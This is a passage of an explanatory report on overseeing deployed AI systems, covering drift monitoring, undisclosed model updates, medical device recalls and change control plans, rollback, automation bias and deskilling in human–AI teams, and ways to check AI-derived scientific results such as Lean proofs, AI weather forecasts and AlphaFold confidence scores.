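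The port could set its triggers accordingly, for example by reassessing the system when the margin falls below three points, when drift exceeds eight points, or after any update. However, it has only about 180 storm arrivals in three months. With so few, chance alone moves a storm accuracy of 75% by about three points either way, and by more if errors cluster, so a margin of one point is hard to distinguish from no margin.

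Ferrario also assigns people responsibility for designing and validating the measurements, for monitoring and for reassessment, and sets control gates at these stages, where a person must approve the next step. At the port, an engineer might be responsible for the monthly figures, while the harbour master decides whether planners may keep using the forecasts. If no one is named as responsible, everyone who receives an alarm may assume that someone else is dealing with it.

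The monitoring procedure, like the rule for assigning levels, has been illustrated only on synthetic data. The synthetic histories included gradual decline, sudden shocks, updates and measurements taken at different intervals. Evidence from real use is scarce in the wider field too. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of tools for monitoring and auditing deployed models, and found many proposed designs and prototypes but fewer evaluations in realistic operation.

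### Updates that users cannot see

People who use a system every day learn how it tends to behave. A planner may know, for example, that its forecasts are too pessimistic about ferries. An update can suddenly make that knowledge wrong. Update opacity occurs when users cannot tell that a system has changed, or why the same input now gives a different output. Ferrario and Hatherley trace it to information that nobody recorded, that is in documents users can't reach in time, or that is too technical for them to use.

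In a hypothetical example from stroke care, a hospital network upgrades the software on its CT scanners, and the provider retrains its triage model on newer images. Overall performance improves slightly, but the model now recommends transfer to a specialist centre more often for some elderly patients, and its advice on borderline cases changes. Four days later, a junior doctor who doesn't know about the update keeps a patient under observation who should have been transferred, and the patient gets worse. The provider can show that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the system arrived, but neither can show that the doctor knew what had changed.

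Announcing every update would make the important ones easy to miss. Ferrario and Hatherley therefore propose telling users about an update when the profile has moved more than a set distance from its baseline, even if the level is the same. In the stroke example, a short banner would say that recommendations for patients over 75 may differ. Users could tap it for details, and auditors would have a full record.

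The rule works only if the profile measures what changed. Two versions of the port's model could both be 88% accurate but give different forecasts for as many as 24% of ships, if the new version corrected every old error and made an equal number of new ones. A profile based on accuracy would show no change. A simple safeguard is to run both versions on the same recent ships and count how many forecasts change, in total and for each type of ship.

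A customer can't make that comparison if the provider changes the model without saying so. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models decide how much an invented investment fund should invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. The study made 248,400 calls to models from five providers in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026. Of the four models in the first round, two were retired within the year and a third was no longer available by the same route. The fourth, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, still had the same dated name.

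Facchini sent GPT-4.1 identical prompts a year apart and found that its overall pattern of bias had changed (p = 0.005 for nine effects tested together). The model's preference for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. That drop was significant when Facchini treated each call as a separate observation, but not in a stricter test that accounted for the use of only 36 founder names. Facchini repeated the prompts five weeks later and detected no further change. The results are good evidence that the output changed, but they don't establish the cause, and Facchini did not record which model the provider actually served in the first round.

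Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, but gave less than they promised in both cases that Facchini could check. An annual audit could therefore describe a model that has since changed. Facchini recommends repeating the audit whenever the model changes and recording the model's version with every response. A port that rents a model could also send it the same 200 old cases every week and check whether the answers change.

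Changes other than replacing the model should also prompt a new assessment. For AI agents in finance, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists several that ordinarily invalidate an earlier assessment, such as use in a new setting, permission to take more consequential actions, the removal of a critical control and new ways for agents to delegate work to one another.

### What happens to medical devices in use

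The best public records of deployed AI are for medical devices. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied all 903 AI-enabled devices listed by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) up to August 2024. They matched each device to US adverse event reports and to safety notices from 18 European countries, then modelled the time from authorisation to recall.

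By the end of the study, 43 devices (4.8%) had been recalled. The median time to recall was 458 days, and a quarter of the recalls took about three years or more. Among recalled devices, the most commonly reported problems were with how people used them (12 devices), the software (11) and the output (10). Monitoring only a model's accuracy could easily miss problems with how people use it.

Twenty-two of the 43 recalled devices had no matching report in either source. Some reports may have used a different product name, but the figure suggests that a hospital shouldn't treat a lack of reports as evidence of safety. According to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, it is also unclear how well the American reporting system captures problems specific to AI. A gradual loss of accuracy is especially unlikely to be reported, because no single wrong answer reveals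 it.

Recalls were less common among devices with a clinical performance study (2.6%) than among those without one (7.8%). The evidence for a link was weaker after Ren and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics. Devices with missing information about such studies had an estimated 1.39 times the hazard of recall (95% interval 0.84 to 3.52). Recalls are a crude measure of harm because a bad device stays on the market if nobody investigates it.

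Few AI medical devices have a baseline for the outcomes that matter most to patients. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) found only three devices evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. For the others, monitoring might show that the outputs have changed, but there is no earlier measurement of patient benefit to compare against.

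### Changes approved in advance

If every update needed a new regulatory review, manufacturers might leave an ageing model in place. If none did, the original approval would soon mean little. The FDA's compromise is the predetermined change control plan, which a manufacturer submits together with the device. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the agency's current guidance, recommends three parts:

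1. A description of the planned changes.
2. A protocol for developing, validating and introducing each change, including the performance it must reach.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the protocol controls the risks.

The manufacturer can make a listed change without a new submission if it follows the protocol, but will probably need one if it departs from the protocol. In an earlier version of the guidance, from December 2024, the FDA also recommended stating on the label that the device has such a plan and how users will learn of changes. The plans are optional, and *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration in 2024* found them in only 28 of 168 devices (16.7%).

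One real example is Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a scarring lung disease from CT scans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), a study with authors from the manufacturer, compared the authorised version with an update that also uses age, sex and lung capacity. It tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The plan required the update to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than the authorised version, after allowing for statistical uncertainty.

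| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease correctly identified | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Patients without it correctly identified | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The update passed. The comparison supports the claim that it is not much worse than the old version, but does not show that it is better. The old version remains as a fallback for patients without a lung-capacity measurement, who made up 29 of the 300.

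Ten points is a generous margin for a device that finds only 41% of cases. A plan should also require comparing later updates with the original version, because several small losses, each acceptable by itself, could add up to a large one. The scans date from 2005 to 2018, so passing this test provides little evidence of how the update handles patients and scanners in 2026, and measuring that requires monitoring after release.

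### When to go back to the old version

Rollback means restoring the previous version of a system. The port should decide what will trigger it before installing an update, since staff who have spent months on a new model will find reasons to give it another week. It could roll back an update if:

- the sequential test, restarted on the day of the update, raises an alarm;
- the trustworthiness level falls;
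- the new version changes more forecasts than the plan allowed;
- anyone finds that the installed version is not the one that passed the tests.

At the deep berths, a single dangerous forecast should be enough to suspend the model while engineers investigate.

Rollback helps only if the update caused the problem. In the stroke example, the scanners had changed, so the old model would have received images unlike its training images. Similarly, if the shipping lines have slowed their ships, the port's old model will mispredict their arrivals. The port can check whether rollback would help by running the old version silently alongside the new one for the first few weeks after the update and comparing both with actual arrivals. If neither is accurate enough, the port should switch to its simple fallback rule.

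Someone also needs the authority to make the switch. In November 2026 Marcus Schabacker of ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation that plans to work with the FDA on tracking AI devices in hospitals, advised buyers to decide how they would notice a failure and who may withdraw a device from use (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026). At the port, that person has to be reachable when the storm arrives at three in the morning, and should have practised the switch on a quiet day.

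## Does human oversight improve the decisions?

The port's planner oversees the system every day and can change any of the 20 proposals on her screen. Whether her checks make an imperfect system safe depends on how many of its errors she catches and how many good forecasts she spoils.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

In this invented example, the planner sees 1,000 forecasts, of which 880 are right. Each forecast is either "late" or "on time". When she rejects one, she plans for the other, so rejecting a wrong forecast always corrects it.

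| | She accepts it | She rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast is right | Appropriate reliance: 836 | Under-reliance: 44 |
| The forecast is wrong | Over-reliance: 60 | Appropriate reliance: 60 |

According to Karnatak and colleagues, research on human–AI interaction often measures appropriate reliance in terms of over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting right advice). *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces concern about reliance to the computer-based decision aids of the 1980s. Users of these aids tended to follow even clearly incorrect advice, which researchers named automation bias.

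The planner corrects 60 forecasts and spoils 44, which raises accuracy from 88% to 89.6%. If she rejected 10% of the right forecasts instead of 5%, she would spoil 88, and accuracy would fall to 85.2%. In general, let a be the AI's accuracy, r the share of wrong advice that a person corrects and s the share of right advice that she spoils. Then

accuracy together = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)r,

which is higher than a only if

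r ÷ s > a ÷ (1 − a).

The more accurate the model is, the harder it is for the planner to improve on it by overruling it. If the model is 88% accurate, she must be more than 7.3 times as likely to reject a wrong forecast as a right one. At the 99.5% accuracy the port requires for its deep berths, she must be more than 199 times as likely.

The condition treats all errors as equally costly. A person can help much more easily if refusing advice triggers a cheap precaution. If the planner can hold a large ship at anchor for €2,000, preventing one €200,000 error pays for 100 needless delays. She may therefore be useful at the deep berths because she can delay ships, even if she is a worse forecaster than the model.

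### What the experiments found

A human-AI team that outperforms the AI may still do worse than the person would have alone, and people usually hope it will beat both. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) uses "complementarity" to mean that the team makes less error than either the human or the AI. Other researchers call this synergy.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analyzed 106 experiments that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, before today's models existed. To compare results across tasks, they used Hedges' g, the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g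 = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone.

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of human or AI (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Deciding between options | −0.27 |
| Creating content, such as text or images | +0.19 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |

The gain for creative tasks could be due to chance, but the difference in results between creative tasks and decisions was statistically significant. Results varied so much between experiments that the average does not reliably predict the result in any one workplace.

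Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which the AI was 73% accurate at each of two tasks. People classified 81% of bird images correctly alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were only 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI. This was below the AI's own 73%, so they must have changed more of its answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

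The people in these experiments may have had too little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same 74 papers and found that a typical study gave people about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. When people received explanations without feedback, the human–AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, it tended to do better (g = 0.30), although the 95% interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies varied the feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain the pattern. The result is still encouraging for the port, where the planner learns within about a day whether a ship was late.

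Two experiments from 2026 are less encouraging. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026), combining human and AI answers gave 69.3% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the items, so choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would still have given only about 78% accuracy. The AI's confidence did little to identify those items because it was similar for right and wrong answers.

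Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people. With the forms of AI assistance they tested, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. An organisation that tracks only overall accuracy might not notice that its staff had become worse at correcting the AI's errors.

In operational work, the size of a correction may indicate whether it will help. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) cites a 2009 analysis of demand forecasts at four supply-chain companies, in which small human adjustments tended to reduce accuracy and larger ones tended to improve it. Perhaps people make large changes when they know something specific and small ones out of habit. The port could check whether this pattern holds for its planners by comparing their changes with actual arrivals.

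### Dividing the work in advance: the MASAI trial

In more than 95% of the human–AI systems that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI beforehand. The MASAI trial tested this kind of division in Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram.

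In the MASAI trial, software estimated the risk of cancer from each mammogram and gave radiologists decision support. Mammograms rated low or intermediate risk went to one radiologist and those rated high risk went to two, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to one radiologist.

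*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,915 women. An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. The detection rates in the table come from *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' diagnoses.

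| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. The trial is strong evidence that this arrangement can save work without losing accuracy, but it does not show that the arrangement reduces interval cancers. The ratio of the new interval cancer rate to the old one was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end of that interval only just met the trial's requirement that the new rate be no more than 20% higher.

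Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the other extra cancers might have been found later, and the rise in sensitivity may partly reflect overdiagnosis. Overdiagnosis is the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm, and it leads to needless treatment. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

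MASAI had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show synergy. That comparison matters, because in another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, AI alone detected about as many cancers as two radiologists. (*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives a ratio of 0.98, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.04.)

### When the AI is wrong

A screening programme can do well overall even if its radiologists are poor at catching the software's mistakes. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Experience therefore gives only partial protection, although the experiment exaggerated the problem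 in one respect, because 12 of the 40 test suggestions were wrong, far more than in clinical use.

People can also rely too much on an AI when it flags nothing. In a small eye-tracking study, ten British screening readers examined mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The port's planner might also look less closely at a ship that the model has not flagged.

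General training may not be enough to stop people from being misled by an AI's errors. In a randomised trial, 44 doctors had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, but they still reasoned less accurately when a language model's suggestions contained deliberate errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have reduced the effect of those errors.

### Does using AI weaken people's own skills?

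The port plans to assign some berths by hand in storms, which assumes that planners can still do so after months of accepting the model's proposals. The best-known evidence of deskilling, the loss of ability through reliance on a tool, comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI software to highlight possible growths. In examinations performed without the software, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% in the three months before its introduction to 22.4% in the three months after.

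Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, gives several reasons for caution. The study was observational, the patients in the two periods differed, and it was unclear whether all the later patients had been randomly assigned to an examination without AI. Budzyń and colleagues also did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could have affected the results. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. However, the later group included more men, who were more likely to have adenomas, and this makes the fall in adenoma detection harder to dismiss.

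Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). They counted the colonoscopies in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
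| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's detection rate changed significantly between the first period and the last, although the data for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall of up to about a quarter in the odds of finding a polyp. The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. Even a temporary loss would be a problem at the port, where planners would have to switch to manual work on the day a storm arrives.

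### Explanations, confidence displays and deciding first

Designers often try to improve oversight by explaining the AI's answers. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference on average. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians, whose diagnoses were 11.3 percentage points less accurate when they had help from a deliberately biased AI. Explaining the AI's predictions with images made no significant difference to that loss. Sánchez points out that many explanations are approximations computed after the prediction, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same output.

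An explanation is more useful if the person can check it. If a planner is told that a ship will be late because it is travelling at only 9 knots, she can look up its current speed. She has nothing to look up if the explanation is a chart showing that "route features" contributed 31% to the forecast.

Confidence displays made no significant difference on average either. Even useful information may not change what people do. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment in which information about a system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

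Another approach is to make people decide before they see the AI's answer. In ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists judged each mammogram without knowing the AI's result, which protected their first judgement from automation bias. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. But the study did not include a comparison group of radiologists who saw the AI's result first, so it does not show how much deciding first contributed to the results.

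Deciding first could also make people cling to their own answers. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through difficult cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4, now an old model, scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. One explanation the researchers proposed but did not test is that doctors held on to their initial diagnoses.

The port could use the method on just two randomly chosen ships a day. The planner would record her own forecast for each ship before seeing the model's, which would take little time. After a year, the port could use about 730 cases to check whether her unaided skill was declining and how often she changed a right answer to a wrong one.

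### The Persona Analyser and trustSense

The Persona Analyser, a European tool that is part of THEMIS 5.0, identifies what users value when they assess an AI system's trustworthiness. Ruston McAleer and Borotis report that users wanted short summaries of their preferences, with details on demand. A summary might state that someone puts fairness above robustness. That could help the port choose between two versions of its model, but it would not help a planner recognise that the forecast for a particular ship is wrong. Ruston McAleer and Borotis report no test of whether people make better decisions with the tool.

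*trustSense* (Kioskli, Fotis and colleagues, 2025) presents a questionnaire that scores how prepared a team is to oversee AI. The questionnaire covers technical skill and qualities such as responsibility, resilience and collaboration. Large teams answer anonymously, while small ones agree on a single set of answers. The tool then gives advice, such as training for weaker teams and mentoring roles for stronger ones.

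The evidence for trustSense does not show that it improves decisions, although Kioskli and colleagues describe it as empirically validated. Experts reviewed the questions, and software then submitted answers for imaginary teams. Higher answers produced higher scores, which shows that the scoring works as designed. In a pilot at a European healthcare provider, two teams scored 3.9 and 3.5 out of 5. Three months after managers had arranged training and mentoring, the teams rated themselves 0.3 to 0.4 points higher on their weak areas. The pilot had no comparison group and did not measure whether the teams caught more of the AI's errors. The teams may have rated themselves higher because they had improved or because they had learned which answers score higher.

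### What an overseer needs

*From model failure to system harm* cites work arguing that clinicians need knowledge, room to think, authority and a real opportunity to intervene for their oversight to be meaningful, and that being present is not enough. EU law requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but organisations still have to provide these conditions in their daily work.

If checking a forecast properly takes ten minutes, a planner at the port with one hour can check only six of the 20, so she depends on the port's rule for which forecasts to refer to her.

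She also needs information that the model lacks. A captain may tell her that an engine has failed, or she may hear that the tug crews are about to strike. If she sees only the data the model used, she has to interpret them better than the model does, and the experiments give little reason to expect that.

The port can test her competence directly by inserting known errors into a training simulator. If the model is 88% accurate and she corrects half of its wrong forecasts, she improves overall accuracy only by wrongly changing fewer than about 7% of the right ones. The errors should be about as rare as in normal work, because people who expect many mistakes are likely to look harder for them.

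Finally, she needs the authority to refuse. If she must write a report when she rejects a proposal but not when she accepts one, accepting will be easier even when she has doubts. Fear of blame can have the same effect. Sánchez notes that doctors may be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a right one. The port could reduce the pressure to accept by judging a refusal on what the planner knew at the time, and by letting her hold a ship at anchor without asking the manager whose customer is waiting.

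## When can a scientific result obtained with AI be relied on?

Scientists usually have longer to check a result than a port planner, who may have only minutes to check a forecast. They can check some results so thoroughly that it hardly matters how an AI system arrived at them. A computer can verify every step of a mathematical proof, and a temperature forecast for tomorrow can be compared with tomorrow's thermometer reading. But a predicted protein structure can take months to test in a laboratory. The harder a result is to check directly, the more scientists have to rely on evidence about the system that produced it.

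### Machine-checked proofs

In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about waves. Waves can focus very sharply for an instant, but the conjecture states that at a typical moment they are much less focused. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI obtained the proof on 18 October and completed a version in Lean the next day.

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs as code. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms by fixed rules, which are the same whoever wrote the proof. Readers therefore don't have to trust OpenAI's model, but they do have to trust that the kernel works and that the code states the right theorem.

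The kernel can have bugs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions that Lean had a soundness bug, the kind of flaw that can let a false proof through. Checking a proof with several independently written kernels makes it less likely that an undetected bug in one of them will lead to a false proof being accepted.

Checking a proof with more kernels does not help if the theorem is misstated. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) demonstrates this by altering Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The altered version in effect asks for two primes whose sum, minus the even number, is zero. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 6 − 20 equals 0, and the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the condition for 20 and every other even number from 6 upwards.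 All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because it proves the altered statement rather than Goldbach's conjecture. Trying the altered statement on 20 is enough to expose the mistake, so anyone relying on a formal proof should read its statement and test it on a few simple cases.

Few people had done this for OpenAI's larger release of 6 October, which contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% came with a complete Lean certificate, but that four days after the release no one had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In mid-November, Xena noted that nobody had yet tested the code systematically.

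OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that Lean catches errors, because about 45% of the manuscripts had some Lean code, and three chosen at random would all lack it about 17% of the time (0.55³). The three may also share a single sign error, in which case they would not be independent evidence.

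Better evidence comes from older mathematics. The company Axiom Math recently used Lean to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof fills tens of thousands of pages. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that, while doing this, the company found 96 errors in 47 published papers. All were minor and correctable, but human reviewers had missed them.

A Lean proof can also establish a theorem without showing that the written proof published beside it is correct. When an AI system translates an argument into Lean, it may replace a faulty step with a valid one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that this kind of mismatch occurred in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. A mathematician who only needs the theorem can use the Lean version, provided that it states the theorem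 correctly, but one who wants to reuse the written argument has to check it separately. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "raw research data", and OpenAI has asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of its newer results.

### Weather forecasts

Observations soon show how good a weather forecast was, although nobody can prove it correct beforehand. Since February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run an AI model, AIFS, alongside its physical model, IFS. IFS uses the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change, whereas AIFS learned from records of past weather. Both models have made forecasts for the same days and places, so ECMWF can compare them on a huge number of cases.

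ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* gives the overall results. *Comparing AIFS and high-resolution IFS (4.4km) simulations for 2-m temperature extremes* (Gascón, 2026) compares the models with weather station readings for extreme temperatures in Europe.

| Forecast | AIFS compared with the physical model |
|---|---|
| Most variables, up to 15 days ahead | Errors 5–15% lower |
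| Rain and snow | As skilful up to a day further ahead |
| Tropical cyclones | Much better position and track, but intensity often too low |
| Extreme cold on flat land | Considerably fewer false alarms |
| Extreme cold in valleys | Worse, because it misses pools of cold air |
| Extreme heat in mountainous areas | Slightly more hits, but many more false alarms |

The average improvement does not apply everywhere. In winter forecasts for three days ahead, AIFS was on average 5.0°C too warm at one valley station, compared with 1.9°C for the physical model. At one mountain-top station, AIFS was 1.4°C too cold and the physical model 4.6°C too cold. AIFS divides the world into cells about 31 km across, which can be too large to represent a narrow valley, while the physical model's cells are about 9 km across.

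Good scores also did not show that AIFS had learned an unphysical link between soil moisture and rain. ECMWF (2026) reports that the first operational version began to forecast blobs of rain far from any real weather system, which staff named "Rain Pox". The link produced these blobs after an update to the physical model changed the soil-moisture data that AIFS starts from. ECMWF corrected the data and retrained the model to give soil moisture less weight. Forecasters could see this fault on a map, but a similar one might go unnoticed for years in a field where results take longer to check.

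Record-breaking weather is an especially hard test for an AI forecasting model because its training data contain nothing as extreme. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares ECMWF's high-resolution physical forecast with three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi. Its data for 2020 include 162,751 cases of record heat, each at one place and time. GraphCast and Fuxi did better than the physical model on temperature overall, but the physical model did better than all three AI models on record heat, cold and wind at almost all forecast ranges. The further a temperature exceeded the old record, the more the AI models underestimated it.

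Six months later, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, reached the opposite conclusion about heat with newer AI models. They argue that the earlier comparison was unfair. Suppose there is a 70% chance that tomorrow's high will be 36°C and a 30% chance that it will be 41°C, and the record is 40°C. An AI model trained to minimise its squared error forecasts the average, 37.5°C, so it never predicts a record. A single run of a physical model gives one possible outcome, so it sometimes predicts 41°C. If researchers look only at days when a record was broken, the physical model will seem better even if both models contain the same information.

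Forecasters often run an ensemble, a set of forecasts that together give probabilities. Wessel and colleagues compared Google's WeatherNext 2, an AI ensemble, with a physical ensemble for 2022. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for record heat was 24% better. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was, 39–45% of records were hotter than every member of the physical ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. A simple statistical correction improved the physical ensemble's Brier score by 14%, which closed part of the gap.

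The observations are also open to dispute, because the grid-cell values come from an analysis that blends measurements with a physical model. Two such analyses agreed on fewer than half of the heat records. When the older analysis was taken as the truth, the physical ensemble had better Brier scores for records than the AI models at some forecast ranges. The AI models did better again when compared with readings from 5,778 weather stations, but by a smaller margin, with WeatherNext 2 holding a 10% advantage three days ahead.

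Neither study tested AIFS, and the newer one covers only heat, while wind matters more to a port. Zhang and colleagues found the physical model better for record winds, whereas *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) found GraphCast better for every kind of record it examined, including wind, when it compared the models' potential accuracy. Potential accuracy assumes an ideal statistical correction, which a port would not have. The port would do better to compare past forecasts from both kinds of model with readings from its own wind gauge.

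### AlphaFold's confidence scores

A protein is a chain of amino acids that usually folds into a particular shape, and its shape largely determines what it does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which Jumper and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2021, predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence. Researchers cannot check most predictions before using them, so they depend on the confidence scores AlphaFold 2 provides.

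One score, pLDDT, rates each amino acid from 0 to 100 on how closely its immediate surroundings are predicted to match an experimental structure. Above 90, the prediction is usually accurate in detail, and between 70 and 90, the backbone of the chain is usually right. Below 50, the predicted shape is best ignored, and that part of the protein may have no fixed shape. The score is a predicted similarity, so 90 does not mean a 90% chance that the structure is right.

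pLDDT can mislead because it is local. Imagine a protein made of two compact parts joined by a flexible link. Both parts may score 95 although AlphaFold has no good evidence about how they sit relative to each other. A chemist who designed a drug to fit the gap between them might be designing it for a gap that doesn't exist. A second score, the predicted aligned error, addresses this. It estimates, in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), how far one amino acid would be from its true position if the prediction and the true structure were lined up at another. Low values within each part and high values between them warn the chemist not to trust the gap.

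Other errors appear in neither score. The human protein 4E-BP2 is largely disordered by itself but folds when it binds to a partner. AlphaFold gives part of it a confident helical shape that resembles the bound form. The prediction describes the protein well only when it is bound, and the score does not show this limitation.

In a *Nature Methods* study, Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold predictions directly with electron density maps from X-ray experiments. Many matched closely, but even some very confident predictions had distorted shapes, wrongly oriented parts or misplaced side chains. The researchers recommend treating the predictions as exceptionally useful hypotheses. A confident prediction is often enough to decide which part of a protein to alter in the next experiment, where a mistake would waste a few weeks. Designing a drug around the exact position of a few atoms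 needs an experimental structure, especially if another molecule binds there.

### Data leakage

Many scientific claims rest on a model's score on data that researchers held back from training. The score is misleading if information about the answers has leaked into training or evaluation.

Suppose researchers have 1,000 brain scans, two from each of 500 people, half of whom have a disease. They put 800 scans chosen at random into the training set and test on the other 200. The model has learned nothing about the disease, but it can recognise a person it has seen before and repeat that person's diagnosis. For about 80% of the test scans, the same person's other scan is in the training set, so the model gets those right. It guesses the rest and is right half the time:

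0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%.

Its accuracy on new patients would be 50%. Keeping both scans of each person on the same side of the train-test split avoids this evaluation error. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) discusses the same error in software that recognizes people's signals to rescue drones, which will have to work for people who weren't in the training data.

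Leakage can also occur before the split. In their textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman simulated 50 samples, divided equally between two classes, and gave each sample 5,000 measurements of pure noise. They picked the 100 measurements most correlated with the classes across all 50 samples, then tested a classifier by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on some samples and tests on the others. The error rate averaged 3%, although no classifier could do better than 50% on new samples. Among 5,000 random measurements, some will match the classes by luck, and the researchers had used the test samples to find them. Choosing the measurements afresh within each training set prevents this leakage.

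A model may also use information that will not exist when someone needs the prediction. Epic's sepsis model, for example, may have used tests that doctors had already ordered.

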